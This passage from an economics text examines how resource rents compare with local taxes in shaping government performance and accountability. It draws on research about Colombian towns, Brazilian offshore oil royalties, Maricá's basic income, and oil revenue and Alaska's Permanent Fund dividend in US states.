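Municipal budgets offer a more direct test of how governments treat people. Martínez's *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (2016) compared what Colombian mayors achieved with property tax and with oil royalties, and found that tax money did more for residents than an equal amount of royalties. The final version, *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2025), reaches the same main conclusion. The estimates below are from the 2016 draft.

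Such a comparison is difficult because towns that collect more tax usually differ in other ways, and may be richer or have better mayors. Martínez avoided this problem by using the land register, the official list of properties and the values on which towns charge property tax. A national agency keeps the registers for most towns. The law requires it to update them every five years, but a town waited about 11 years between updates of its urban register. When an update came, official values and tax bills jumped. On average, property tax revenue rose by 25 percent, or about 6,000 pesos (a little over two US dollars) per resident.

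Mayors could still have arranged for updates at convenient times, so Martínez checked 30 characteristics of towns, including population, crime, election results and other revenue. Only the number of parties running for the town council changed noticeably around the time of an update. In 2011 and 2012, about 80 percent of the towns that had an update were on a list the agency had drawn up at the start of the year. President Álvaro Uribe had also set the agency targets for updating registers, which helps explain why 60 percent of the towns in the study had an update between 2006 and 2010.

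To study royalties, Martínez used changes in the world oil price, as Dube and Vargas had. He took each town's average oil royalties from 2000 to 2004 and looked at what happened between 2005 and 2011 as the price changed. At the 2008 peak, the average oil town received about 100,000 pesos more per resident than in 2005, equal to roughly a fifth of the average town's budget.

Royalties should have had an advantage over property taxes in this comparison, because Martínez measured the services that royalties were meant to fund. By law, towns had to spend at least 75 percent of their royalties on education, health, water and sanitation until they reached national targets, and few oil towns had reached most of those targets. Mayors had to pass 15 to 25 percent of their property tax revenue to an environmental agency, but they could spend the rest as they liked.

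After a land-register update, school enrollment rose by 0.8 percent and an index of water quality improved by 12 percent. The chance that a town's water was safe to drink rose by 7.6 percentage points. The chance that every poor resident had subsidized health insurance rose by 3 points, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker. Infant mortality did not change, which Martínez does not find surprising because town halls only partly control whether infants survive.

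In the draft, Martínez estimated that an extra 10,000 pesos per resident (about four dollars) from property tax raised enrollment by 1.4 percent and improved water by 14 percent, while the same amount from royalties had almost no effect. He put the effect of tax at ten or more times that of royalties. In the abstract of the published version, he writes only that the effect of tax is larger.

The multiple calls for caution because an update raised a town's total revenue by only about 1 percent, and it is hard to see how so little money could improve the water by 12 percent. If Martínez's theory is right, higher tax bills made people watch the whole budget, so officials spent the other 99 percent better too. That would strengthen the case that taxation makes governments more accountable, but the estimate per peso would then exaggerate what the tax money itself bought. An update might also have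 changed how a town was run in other ways that none of the 30 characteristics captured.

It is also unfair to expect royalties in the richest oil towns to improve services as much per peso as taxes do. At the rate Martínez estimated for property tax, an extra 100,000 pesos per resident would have raised enrollment by 14 percent. Enrollment averaged 88 percent, so that increase would have pushed it past 100 percent, and some drop in returns was unavoidable. But towns with much smaller royalties showed no robust improvement either, and they still had many children out of school and unsafe water.

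### Where the royalties went

Misconduct may explain some of the difference. Colombia's national watchdog agency can discipline local officials, remove them from office and ban them from politics. Martínez found that higher royalties made it more likely that the agency would prosecute a mayor and senior staff, find them guilty and remove them. According to the published abstract, the effect is strongest for misconduct related to public spending.

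The evidence on taxes seems to be stronger in the published paper than in the draft. In the draft, higher property tax appeared to make prosecutions less likely, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the published abstract, Martínez states without that qualification that higher tax revenue makes the agency less likely to prosecute the mayor.

Prosecutions depend on scrutiny as well as wrongdoing, and a national agency may watch towns more closely when they have just received a lot of oil money. The finding still shows that an outside agency could remove a mayor whom local people might not have been able to stop. But removing officials did not make up for the services that royalties had not bought.

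Martínez suggests that taxes made residents more demanding. In the draft, protests about local public services became more likely when property tax rose and less likely when royalties rose. The difference was not statistically significant, and he calls this evidence suggestive. It is weak evidence about what residents knew or wanted, which experiments can test more directly. Colombian mayors also could not run for re-election, so voters could not reward or punish them at the next election in the usual way.

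Several other explanations might account for the gap between taxes and royalties:

- **Unstable revenue.** Royalties swing with the oil price, so a careful mayor might save them, as Argentina's oil provinces did when they used royalties to reduce debt. But Colombia's oil towns spent significantly more in 2006 and 2007, when royalties were high, and their services did not improve.
- **Slow projects.** A water system takes longer to build than a classroom, so royalties may simply need more time to show results. Martínez therefore added up each town's royalties over the years and followed the oil towns for seven years. The results for royalties looked worse, with significant declines in water quality and in health insurance for the poor. New tax revenue also brought more schools, while new royalties did not, even though towns put nearly all of both into buildings and other fixed investment.
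- **Weak administration.** Oil towns might waste money whatever its source. But when an oil town had its land register updated, services improved about as much as they did elsewhere.
- **Armed groups.** Guerrillas or paramilitaries may have stolen the royalties, as Dube and Vargas's account of missing funds would suggest. Martínez found that FARC activity did rise with the oil price, but only in the towns with the largest royalties. Towns with smaller royalties had no such rise and still did not improve.

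Theft by armed groups remains the most troubling of these for the theory about taxation, because the data look much the same whether a mayor stole the missing money or handed it over at gunpoint. The war may also have affected tax collection. Ch, Shapiro and colleagues (2018) argue in *Endogenous Taxation in Ongoing Internal Conflict* that internal conflict lets locally powerful groups take control of tax and property institutions. A new land register may change little in such a town. This does not obviously undermine Martínez's method, since a national agency largely decided when registers were updated, but about a quarter of updates brought no increase in property tax.

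Martínez's results support the taxation effect, but they do not show that it depends on labor, because property tax falls on land and buildings. A retired homeowner pays it, while a landless farm worker pays none directly. If this kind of accountability depends on who pays the tax, people who lose their jobs could keep some leverage as long as they own taxable property. People with neither work nor property would have to rely on others to monitor the budget.

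### The royalty reform

In 2011 Colombia amended its constitution to change how it shares out royalties, and the new system started in 2012. Until then, between 60 and 84 percent of oil royalties had gone to the departments and municipalities that produced the oil, and another 8 percent to the ports that shipped it. The reform cut the producers' share and sent much more to the rest of the country. It also tightened control over projects by requiring approval from boards of national, departmental and municipal officials.

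If rents weaken the need to tax, the towns that lost royalties should have started taxing more. Castaneda found that they did, but not by enough to replace the lost royalties. The towns that gained royalties collected less tax, and their total income did not change. This is good evidence that royalties replace local taxes, because the same reform raised tax collection in some towns and lowered it in others.

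*Avoiding a natural resource curse*, which covers 1,078 municipalities from 2006 to 2017, finds that oil and mining towns with more efficient administrations made a greater effort to collect taxes. A town that had relied on royalties for years may have lacked the staff or up-to-date records to resume taxing its residents.

The effects on living standards were more encouraging than Martínez's results for the earlier period. Economists who studied households across the country found that the reform reduced poverty and improved incomes, employment, housing, health and education. The reform did not clearly increase formal jobs or jobs in services. They tested three explanations for the gains: more capable local governments, less competition over the money and tighter control of officials. Their evidence supported the first.

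It is unclear how this fits with Castaneda's finding that towns which gained royalties ended up with no more total income. Residents may have benefited from the lower taxes. Departments may also have paid for projects in a town without the money passing through the town's budget. Moderate sums spread over many towns may do more good than large sums in a few, which would fit both Martínez's result and the gains after 2012.

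The evidence is weakest on whether tighter control helped. Approval boards can stop a mayor from building something useless or awarding a contract to a relative, but they can also delay a useful project for years. *Commodity Booms, Local State Capacity, and Development* (2024) raises the same problem in Peru, where strict rules on mining revenue may reduce corruption but make it harder for local governments to spend the money. In Colombia, the effect of the royalty rules is also hard to isolate because towns were changing for unrelated reasons. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and the government was negotiating with the FARC from 2012 until the peace agreement of 2016.

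The reform also shows that votes can give people leverage that does not depend on producing anything. Before 2012, only about 18 percent of municipalities produced or shipped oil, and most Colombians lived in places that received little of the royalty money. Those places had no oil workers who could strike and no pipeline to block, but their residents could vote in national elections. A congress that mostly represented such places could change the constitution to give them a share of the royalties.

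## Brazil: towns paid royalties for offshore oil

Most Brazilian oil comes from rigs far out at sea. The law gives part of the royalties to the towns on the coast facing the rigs, although few of their residents have anything to do with the industry.

The national statistics bureau extends coastal towns' borders out to sea, and a town's royalty payment depends mainly on how much of an oilfield lies within them. In *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, Monteiro and Ferraz (2011) trace the rise in these payments to a 1997 law that raised royalties from 5 percent of the value of output to as much as 10 percent and tied them to the world oil price. Payments to towns rose from 167 million reais in 1997 to 4.7 billion in 2008, adjusted for inflation.

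Oil production itself has little effect on the rest of the local economy. Ships and helicopters supply the rigs from a few large ports, and specialized crews live elsewhere. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, estimated that each extra real of offshore oil output raised a town's total output by about 38 centavos (hundredths of a real). That is roughly what the oil alone adds, since about 40 percent of the value of Brazil's oil output counts as national income. Farming, services and government together gained less than one centavo. Monteiro and Ferraz likewise found no extra firms or private-sector jobs.

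The royalties are therefore close to income without labor, which makes Brazil a good test of what officials do with money that nobody in town earned. We can learn little from it about what happens to people whose work has lost its value, because residents' jobs are worth as much as before.

### The missing money

Well-run towns may attract more revenue, so Caselli and Michaels used only the part of each town's revenue that its oil output predicts, a technique called instrumental variables. The technique works if oil output has nothing to do with how well a town is run, and if oil affects residents only through the town's budget. The lack of any effect on the rest of the economy supports the second condition. To check the first, they compared places in 1970, before nearly all the offshore discoveries. Places that later had oil were slightly poorer than others in similar locations, but had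 about the same schooling, literacy, housing and access to water and electricity.

The study compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had none. Each area is one town, or several that shared a border in 1970 and later split. In the average oil area, oil brought the town government about 130 reais per resident in 2000, close to a fifth of its revenue. A real at 2000 prices was worth about one US dollar in 2008.

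The towns reported spending 82 centavos of each extra real. The table compares the main items with what Caselli and Michaels could measure in the census and in official records.

| Budget area | Reported spending per extra real | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban services | 18 centavos | More homes with garbage collection, but also more people in favelas; no clear change in electricity, water or sewage |
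| Education and culture | 14 centavos | For each extra million reais, 3 more teachers and 2 more classrooms by 2005 |
| Transport | 13 centavos | Slightly fewer paved town roads |
| Health and sanitation | 11 centavos | No clear change in hospitals or clinics |
| Payments to households | 5 centavos | No rise in the welfare payments that households received |

When Caselli and Michaels looked at changes over time instead of differences between places, the gains in garbage collection and schools disappeared, though clinics improved.

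They call the gap between reported spending and results "missing money". Its size is hard to estimate. Towns reported spending about 138,000 of each extra million reais on education and culture. If all of that had gone to the three teachers and none to the classrooms, each teacher would have cost about 45,000 reais, when income per person was roughly 4,000. This exaggerates the waste, because education budgets pay for other things too.

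Caselli and Michaels (2009), in the working paper of the same title, tried a more careful test on housing. Even at the most favorable end of each estimate's margin of error, they found that housing five families and connecting them to services cost the towns over 200,000 reais, about twice a reasonable price. That result uses the estimates of changes over time. The estimates that compare places, and all those for schools and health, are consistent with normal prices at their most favorable end. The towns very probably got too little for the money, but the data can't show whether a third of it disappeared or nearly all.

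Household income includes benefits that a list of services misses, such as wages for tending public gardens. If a town had divided its oil money equally, everyone's income would have risen by one real for each real of revenue per resident. The poorest fifth of residents gained about 9 centavos per real, and the margin of error rules out much more than 17. In the average oil area, this gain comes to around 11 reais per person a year. Average income did not rise measurably, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of 90 centavos per real.

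Some explanations that don't involve misuse of the money do not fit the evidence. State and federal governments did not withdraw their own teachers from oil towns. They may have run fewer clinics there, but the table counts only the towns' own clinics, so this can't explain why those did not clearly increase. Population did not grow faster in oil towns, so newcomers did not dilute the benefits. Projects take time, but these towns had been receiving oil money for years, and they had no more paved roads in 2005 despite the transport spending they reported in 2000.

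The small number of oil areas is a more serious problem. Two of them, which include the towns of Macaé and Rio das Ostras, received so much royalty money that the estimates become very imprecise without them. The main conclusions hold when Caselli and Michaels add places with oil on land, although the oil there may have affected the local economy directly.

### Where the money may have gone

In the 2009 working paper, Caselli and Michaels found that oil revenue was associated with larger houses for municipal workers but not for anyone else. They also searched the archive of Brazil's national news agency for stories that mentioned a town, its mayor and a word such as "embezzlement" or "corruption", and found that such stories were more common for towns with very high oil output. They found the same pattern when they checked which of 723 federal police operations between 2003 and 2008 involved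 a current or former mayor.

In both searches, the results depended on a town's total oil output, and output per resident made no difference. A larger total may tempt a mayor regardless of the amount per resident, but reporters and police may also watch towns famous for oil money more closely. In 2008, police accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest producer, of diverting up to 250 million reais, more than an average town's yearly budget. Caselli and Michaels describe all of this evidence as circumstantial.

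Monteiro and Ferraz found that towns also spent royalties on employees. They followed 157 coastal towns from 1997 to 2008, using oil output to predict royalties and comparing each town with itself over time. For every 1,000 reais of royalties per resident, towns had about 7 more employees per 1,000 residents. Brazilian law forbids towns to hire permanent staff with royalties, and almost all the new employees lacked tenure.

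Towns spent only part of the money on these jobs. In a town of 1,000 people, that increase in royalties would be a million reais. Monteiro and Ferraz's budget estimates imply that the town would spend about 190,000 of it on payroll, or some 26,000 per new employee. It would spend another 200,000 on outside contractors and temporary labor, a category that has included free concerts and hiring through charities, according to Brazilian newspapers. About 230,000 would go to investment.

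Towns employed more people in schools and health services, but school enrollment, teaching hours and dropout rates did not improve, and the number of clinics did not increase. As in Argentina's provinces, some residents received salaries paid from the rents, but benefits to the rest are much harder to find.

### What voters knew

Brazilian mayors face competitive elections every four years, so residents could have voted out the ones who wasted the money. But in 2000, the first year in which mayors could run for a second consecutive term, Monteiro and Ferraz estimate that a mayor whose town received one standard deviation more in royalties (a typical difference between towns) was 16 percentage points more likely to win re-election. The average chance was about one in two. In 1996, before the boom, royalties had made no difference to whether the party in office kept the town hall, so oil towns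 did not simply favor incumbents.

Monteiro and Ferraz think voters misjudged their mayors because they underestimated the budget. Suppose a mayor has 200 to spend, but residents believe it is 100. The mayor delivers services worth 110 and wastes or steals the other 90. Residents conclude that the mayor is unusually capable and vote for another term, so the mayor can win without rigging the election or buying votes. If residents learn that the budget was 200, they will think the same record is terrible.

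Surveys in Campos suggest that this kind of mistake was possible. In 2002, 58 percent of respondents did not know what royalties were. By March 2004, 81 percent considered the town rich, and most of them credited oil. But when a local bulletin asked in May how much oil money the town received each month, 66 percent chose a range below the correct one of 20 to 50 million reais, and only 15 percent guessed too high. Campos was better educated than most of Brazil, so people in remote towns may have known even less.

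By the 2008 election, royalties gave mayors no reliable advantage. Two large newspapers averaged about 10 articles a year on towns' oil royalties until 2006, then 30 in 2007 and 100 in 2008. Mayors of oil-rich towns did worse in the 2008 election where there was a local television station or newspaper. Monteiro and Ferraz conclude that voters learned and that oil does not make leaders unaccountable.

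The evidence for learning is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The data on local media cover only 77 towns and one election, and towns with their own newspaper may differ in other ways. Rio de Janeiro's audit court was also restricting public hiring by then, so mayors may have lost their advantage because they could no longer add jobs. The 2004 results are also hard to interpret. Royalties still helped the ruling party that year, but many mayors had already served two terms, and only 24 oil-rich towns had a mayor who could run again.

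Monteiro and Ferraz write that voters eventually "oust the incumbent", but their estimate for 2008 shows only that mayors with a great deal of oil money did about as well in the election as mayors without it. If voters had been judging results against budgets, the mayors with oil money should have done worse.

Another explanation is patronage, in which case voters may knowingly trade their votes for jobs. Monteiro and Ferraz doubt this because temporary jobs, which a mayor can take away from disloyal workers, did not help mayors more than permanent ones, and because mayors who could not run again hired just as eagerly. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, used the same royalty rule and found that oil money raised re-election rates where institutions were weak. They theorize that weak institutions let mayors divert the money into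 patronage. Better information would do much more good if Monteiro and Ferraz are right than if voters already understand the trade they are making.

### Corruption and candidates

Besides royalties, Brazilian towns receive money that they do not raise themselves. In towns with fewer than about 50,000 people, local taxes supply 6 percent of revenue, and the largest source is a federal transfer based on population. The transfer rises in steps, so a town of 10,200 people falls into a higher bracket than an otherwise similar town of 10,150 and receives noticeably more.

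Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, used a method called regression discontinuity at seven of these steps to see what extra money does. Because some towns received more or less than the formula specified, and someone may have tampered with the population figures behind the payments, the researchers used the statistics bureau's own estimates to calculate what each town should have received.

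The corruption data came from a federal program that has chosen towns by public lottery since 2003 and audited their spending of federal money. Auditors found some irregularity in 79 percent of the sample's 1,202 audited towns, and a serious one, such as fraud or rigged bidding, in 46 percent. A 10 percent increase in transfers raised the share of towns with any irregularity by 4.7 percentage points and the share with a serious one by 7.3 points. It also raised the re-election rate of mayors who ran again by 4 points and lowered the share of their opponents with a college degree by 2.7 points.

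Although corruption was common, irregularities involved on average only about 5 percent of the money that auditors examined, and serious ones about 2 percent. Fraud at those rates would explain little of the missing royalty money. But the auditors mostly examined grants for specific federal projects, which are probably harder to steal from than royalties that a mayor can spend on almost anything.

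Brollo and colleagues explain their results with a model in which voters know the size of the budget but can't see how much the mayor takes or how able the mayor is, so they judge the mayor by the services they receive. Suppose voters expect any mayor to take 10. With a budget of 100, a mayor who takes 20 instead cuts services from 90 to 80, a fall of 11 percent. With a budget of 200, the same theft cuts services from 190 to 180, a fall of 5 percent. The smaller fall does less damage to the mayor's reputation, so a larger budget makes stealing safer even when voters know its size.

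The test compared mayors whose audit reports came out before an election with mayors whose reports came out after it. Voters appeared to punish exposed corruption less in towns just above a population threshold, where budgets were larger.

The model also explains the weaker opponents. A larger budget makes office more attractive, especially to people who lose little if caught. Well-educated candidates have better careers to risk, so they become a smaller share of those who run. Mayors then face easier competition and can take more. *The Effect of Oil Windfalls on Corruption* (Baragwanath Vogel, 2020) develops a similar model for oil royalties, in which windfalls attract corrupt candidates and voters can no longer tell honest politicians from dishonest ones. Monteiro and Ferraz, however, found no change in the education of mayors' opponents in oil towns.

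Stephan Litschig found in earlier work that extra transfers raised educational outcomes. Brollo and colleagues cite this finding in *The political resource curse*, a VoxEU column about their study, and accept that extra transfers may improve public services. But they think these benefits came with a general decline in how well local government worked. The law requires towns to spend 15 percent of this transfer on education and another 15 percent on health, which may help explain why some of it reached schools.

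In Colombia, property taxes improved services more than royalties did. Brazilian towns offer a weaker test of that idea because they collected so little tax to begin with. Caselli and Michaels found that royalties caused no significant change in local taxes, and Monteiro and Ferraz found a small increase. The poor results in oil towns therefore came from governments that had never depended much on taxing their residents, rather than from governments that had stopped taxing them.

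### Maricá's basic income

Maricá, a coastal town east of Rio de Janeiro, has used some of its royalties to pay residents directly. It faces Tupi, the giant offshore field that Petrobras announced in 2007, and the town's income rose sharply as the field came into production. In 2013 the town government introduced the mumbuca, a local currency worth one real that only businesses in Maricá accept. The money residents receive therefore has to pass through a local business before it can leave town.

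In late 2019 the town expanded its payments into a basic income for about 42,000 people, roughly a quarter of the population. Eligibility was narrower than for Alaska's oil dividend, which goes to nearly everyone. Recipients had to have lived in Maricá for at least three years, be on the national register for social programs and belong to a household earning no more than three times the minimum wage. The town paid each of them 130 mumbucas a month, raised this to 300 in 2020 during the pandemic and later reduced it to around 200.

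At the original rate, the program cost about 66 million reais a year. In 2004, when a real bought considerably more, Campos received at least that much in oil money every four months. Other large oil towns could have afforded something similar, and the royalty rules would have allowed it.

A cash payment also avoids part of the information problem. Few residents can tell whether a road cost twice what it should have, but anyone entitled to 130 mumbucas knows whether the money has arrived. Residents can't learn from the payment how much the town received in total, though, so a mayor could pay the benefit on time and still waste the rest.

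The basic income's effect on people's lives is hard to isolate because Maricá was also spending its royalties on free buses and other programs, and the pandemic began only months after the expansion. The case is stronger evidence that a government living on resource rents can choose to share them.

It is less clear what would make a government keep paying. The Workers' Party has governed Maricá since 2009, and voters may be rewarding it for a policy they like or protecting an income they associate with the party. Either motive gives the mayor a reason to continue. If officials apply the written rules evenly, recipients are also less exposed to political pressure than Formosa's public employees, because a governor can choose whom to hire. But the town created the benefit by local law and can cut it the same way.

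The money depends on the oil price, the exchange rate and the output of a few fields, none of which Maricá controls. The town has put part of its royalties into a savings fund, which could cover the payments in a bad year but not after the oil runs out. A change in the law could end the income sooner. Caselli and Michaels noted in 2009 that most of the royalty bills then before the Brazilian congress would have reduced the share going to local governments. As in Colombia, most voters live in places that would gain from such a change.

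## Louisiana, Texas and Alaska: oil revenue in American states

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, so it offers a much longer record than Maricá of what happens when a government that lives on rents pays some of them out in cash. The United States is also a rich, old democracy. Its states elect their own legislatures, set their own taxes, and fund schools, universities, prisons and roads. Federal judges and prosecutors can step in when state officials break the law. If rents make governments worse even there, poverty and weak national institutions can't be the whole explanation.

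### The statistical record

In *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008), the political scientists Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe combined 73 years of data on the states, beginning in 1929, with case studies of Texas and Louisiana. They found that states more dependent on oil and coal grew more slowly, did worse on measures of development and had less competitive elections.

The electoral result is the most informative about how governments treat people, and it agrees with the evidence from Argentina's provinces. But Louisiana and Texas had another reason for lopsided elections. *When Are Resources Curses and Blessings* (Clay and Portnykh 2016) points out that a single party dominated the former Confederate states from about 1900 to 1970. Southern Democrats had shut nearly all Black citizens out of voting before the big oil discoveries. Any estimate of oil's effect on elections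 therefore depends on how well it separates that effect from the effect of one-party rule.

The growth result is easier to check, because Goldberg and his coauthors shared their data and Clay and Portnykh reran the analysis. They reproduced a resource curse, finding that a doubling of a state's resource wealth was associated with about 2 percent lower income per person in 2000. In yearly data, a rise of one standard deviation in minerals' share of state income was associated with growth half a percentage point to a full point slower. When they compared whole decades from 1880 to 2000, the effect was practically zero. For the widely studied period from 1980 to 2000, the result depended on the length of the interval, the type of resource and the way of valuing it.

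Growth rates can also be misleading for places that got rich early. Suppose oil has raised one state's income to 200 while its neighbor earns 100, and each gains 50 over the next twenty years. The oil state has grown by 25 percent and its neighbor by 50, which looks like a resource curse, although people in the oil state are still better off. Western mining states had incomes more than double the national average in 1880, and Clay and Portnykh do not find their slow growth afterward surprising. Between 1970 and 1998, states with more mineral income also had higher incomes per person. Michaels compared counties in and around Texas, Louisiana and Oklahoma and found that those with large oilfields were richer in 1959, though their lead later shrank.

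*Resource-Richness and Economic Growth in Contemporary U.S* (Jaimes and Gerlagh, 2017) found that resource-rich states grew faster than others between 1997 and 2014, when new drilling methods opened up shale oil and gas. It also cites evidence that oil booms from 1970 to 2008 increased public spending on education, a clearer benefit than most Brazilian oil towns got from their oil revenue. Over a longer period, 1936 to 2015, *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Resources on Economic Outcomes* (Clay and Portnykh, 2018) found that resources had no effect on growth in income per person. Instead, people moved, and states rich in coal and farmland gained population more slowly as those industries shed workers. Moving helped these workers, but it depended on other states having jobs to offer.

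The case that oil makes American states poorer is therefore weak. Clay and Portnykh also excluded Alaska from both studies as an extreme outlier, so their averages omit the state most useful for studying how people live on rents.

Egan, Schneider and Tyburski (2020), in *Deep Determinants of Corruption*, studied federal convictions of public officials in all fifty states, including Alaska, from 1976 to 2012. They argue that resource money makes corrupt states more corrupt but does not affect cleaner ones. Where officials and businesses have already learned to trade favors, new money gives them more to trade. Egan and colleagues think corruption itself makes later corruption more likely, much as heavy drinking in youth may make heavy drinking later more likely, apart from any inborn tendency.

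The Journalist's Resource's *Corrupt US states get more corrupt after gaining revenue from natural resources* reports that a rise of one standard deviation in mining tax revenue went with 21 percent more corruption convictions in states that had roughly 5.5 or more convictions per million residents in the early 1980s. Colorado, which started with little corruption, gained mining revenue around 2000 and had no such rise. The effect looks smaller for Tennessee, which had 16 convictions per million in 1990. The researchers estimate that it would have had 1.12 more, or about 7 percent, if it had received Louisiana's resource revenue.

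Convictions depend on prosecutors too, as in Colombia, so the researchers adjusted for the hours federal attorneys spent in court. They could not observe bribes that nobody prosecuted. Still, these were federal cases, and a governor can't call off a federal prosecutor. Alaska has needed that protection. After 2006, federal prosecutors convicted several Alaska legislators who had taken bribes from VECO, an oilfield services company, while the legislature was deciding how heavily to tax oil. *Rent Protection and Political Corruption* presents a theory, consistent with this case, that a more valuable resource makes a bribe worth more to the company that pays it.

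### Louisiana and Texas

Huey Long became governor of Louisiana in 1928 after promising free schoolbooks and better roads. The state already had a severance tax, which companies pay when they extract oil or gas or cut timber. Long's allies rewrote the tax to raise more money and used it to buy textbooks for every schoolchild, including pupils at Catholic schools. The state also expanded its paved roads from about 300 miles when Long took office to more than 2,000 by 1935. Drivers, rather than oil companies, paid for most of this work, because the state borrowed the money and repaid it from a gasoline tax.

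Long's attempt to raise more money from the oil industry nearly ended his career. In 1929 he proposed a tax of five cents on every barrel refined in the state, aimed at Standard Oil's huge refinery in Baton Rouge. The state House impeached him on charges that included bribery and misuse of state funds. His trial collapsed when fifteen senators, just enough to prevent a conviction, declared they would vote to acquit him whatever the evidence. He got his tax in 1934, when he controlled the state from a seat in the US Senate. Standard Oil began laying off workers, and Long agreed to give back four of the five cents if the company refined mostly Louisiana oil. The company had bargaining power because refining, unlike drilling, employed thousands of voters.

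Long built a political machine while giving residents books, roads and bridges. State employees had to give part of their pay to his campaign fund. Laws passed by his allies in 1934 extended his control to local police, teachers' jobs and the officials who ran elections. The legislature also put a special tax on advertising in the larger newspapers, most of which opposed him. The US Supreme Court struck down that tax in 1936, a few months after an assassin killed Long. Federal prosecutors later won a fraud conviction against Richard Leche, whom the machine had made governor that year. By then, few Louisiana institutions could have overturned the tax or convicted Leche.

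Poor white farmers gained most from Long's program, and his career depended on their votes. In 1934 Louisiana abolished the poll tax, a yearly fee that had kept many of them from voting. Black Louisianans made up more than a third of the population, and very few could vote. Their children also received free textbooks, but the state funded their schools far worse. Segregationist beliefs would explain this even if bargaining power played no role, but the two explanations are hard to separate because those beliefs were also why so few Black residents could vote.

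Texas had more oil than Louisiana but no politician like Huey Long. Most Texas oil lay under private land, so royalties went to landowners as well as to the state, and a large class of independent producers emerged who used their money in politics. From the 1930s the Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, kept prices up for these producers by limiting how much each well could pump. The state also owned some land in West Texas, which it had set aside for its universities in the nineteenth century. After drillers struck oil there in 1923, the royalties went into a permanent endowment for higher education, which politicians could not easily use to reward supporters.

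Texas schools depend heavily on local property taxes, so residents see what they pay for them, much like the Colombian homeowners whose tax bills rose after a land survey. Oil did let Texas avoid an individual income tax. James notes that four of the seven states without one (Wyoming, Alaska, Texas and Nevada) are rich in resources.

Private ownership and a constitutional endowment plausibly kept Texas governors from controlling oil money the way Long did. But Louisiana was also poorer, and Long was an unusually gifted and ruthless politician. Comparing only two states can't show which of these differences mattered most.

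### Alaska ends its income tax and starts paying residents

Alaska received its first oil fortune in 1969, before it had pumped much oil, when companies paid the state about $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, on the Arctic coast. Legislators soon spent the money. According to Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, residents then feared that politicians would waste the coming royalties as well, and that a state dependent on oil would run short of money whenever production slowed.

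In 1976, a year before the trans-Alaska pipeline opened, Alaska voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income must go into it. The state can invest the principal but can't spend it unless voters amend the constitution again. Legislators can spend what the investments earn. The Alaska Supreme Court explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the fund needed an amendment because the constitution's drafters had regarded earmarking revenue for a fixed purpose as "a fiscal evil". They wanted each year's legislature and governor to be free to decide how to spend the state's revenue, and responsible for the result.

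By 1980 Alaska's oil revenue was so large that the legislature abolished the personal income tax. Governor Jay Hammond signed the repeal reluctantly and later regretted it. Alaska has no state sales tax either, so most residents pay the state very little directly, and *t* in the school example fell almost to zero. A new business outside the oil industry can cost the state money, because its workers pay no income tax but have children to educate. Alaskan economists call this the "Alaska disconnect".

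In the same year the legislature decided to pay residents a dividend from the fund's earnings. Hammond, its main champion, expected people who received a check to defend the fund against politicians who wanted to raid it. The first version set the dividend at $50 for each year a person had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. Two recent arrivals sued, and in 1982 a federal court, this time the US Supreme Court, ruled that the plan denied newcomers the equal protection of the law. The ruling led the state to pay everyone the same amount, $1,000 that first year.

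Children receive their own dividends, and so do refugees and other noncitizens with permanent residence. An applicant must have lived in Alaska for at least a year. People in prison for a felony do not qualify.

The law set the amount by a formula with three steps. The corporation that manages the fund adds up its net income over the last five fiscal years and takes 21 percent of the total. It transfers half of that to a dividend account. The state then divides the account by the number of eligible people:

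dividend = 0.21 × 0.50 × (five years' net income) ÷ (eligible residents)

Twenty-one percent of five years' income is about one average year's income, so the formula gives residents roughly half of what the fund earns in a typical year. Averaging also softens a crash. In 2016 the formula called for a transfer of $1.362 billion, which implies net income of about $12.97 billion over five years:

- 21 percent of $12.97 billion is $2.724 billion.
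- Half of that is $1.362 billion.
- Divided among about 680,000 shares, it comes to roughly $2,000 each.

The last figure is approximate because the state also covers some other costs from the account. The number of shares comes from what the state actually paid that year.

Most of the money for Alaska's dividend now comes from shares, bonds and property around the world. Oil revenue added to the fund equaled 12.2 percent of its value in 1982 and 0.6 percent in 2016. The dividend therefore depends little on the local economy or on current oil production, which makes its effects easier to measure.

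### Work, poverty and public opinion

Jones and Marinescu asked whether people work less when the state pays them every year for living there. They could not compare recipients with non-recipients inside the state because nearly all Alaskans get the dividend. Instead, they compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states that matched it before 1982 in employment, industries, age and education. Eibl and Hertog used the same method to compare countries.

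Jones and Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs. The share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. Some of these people may have cut their hours and others may have taken a part-time job after having none, but the data do not show how many did each. Studies of lottery winners suggest that payments of this size should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think extra demand offset this effect, because families spent their dividends in Alaskan shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. Consistent with this, employment held up better in businesses that sell locally than in those that compete with producers elsewhere.

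The match between the real and the synthetic Alaska was good but imperfect, closer than the same method achieved for at least 68 percent of other states. A harder problem is that Alaska had just finished building the pipeline, and it abolished its income tax two years before the first dividend. No mixture of other states did the same. Feinberg and Kuehn, whom Jones and Marinescu cite, compared Alaskans with one another as the dividend rose and fell, and found that larger payments reduced hours worked. Their method leaves out the extra jobs created when people spend the dividend, so their finding and Jones and Marinescu's can both be right.

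The average family received about $3,900 a year, far too little to live on. The study is good evidence that people do not quit their jobs over a modest payment. It can't show what they would do if the payment were large enough to replace a wage, as some proposals for sharing AI income would require.

Modest payments matter more to poor families. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, at the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept roughly 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year. It matters most in remote villages, where cash jobs are scarce and heating fuel is expensive. Even in Fairbanks, one of the larger towns, a mother of two planned to spend $2,600 of her family's $3,000 on a heating-fuel bill (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*).

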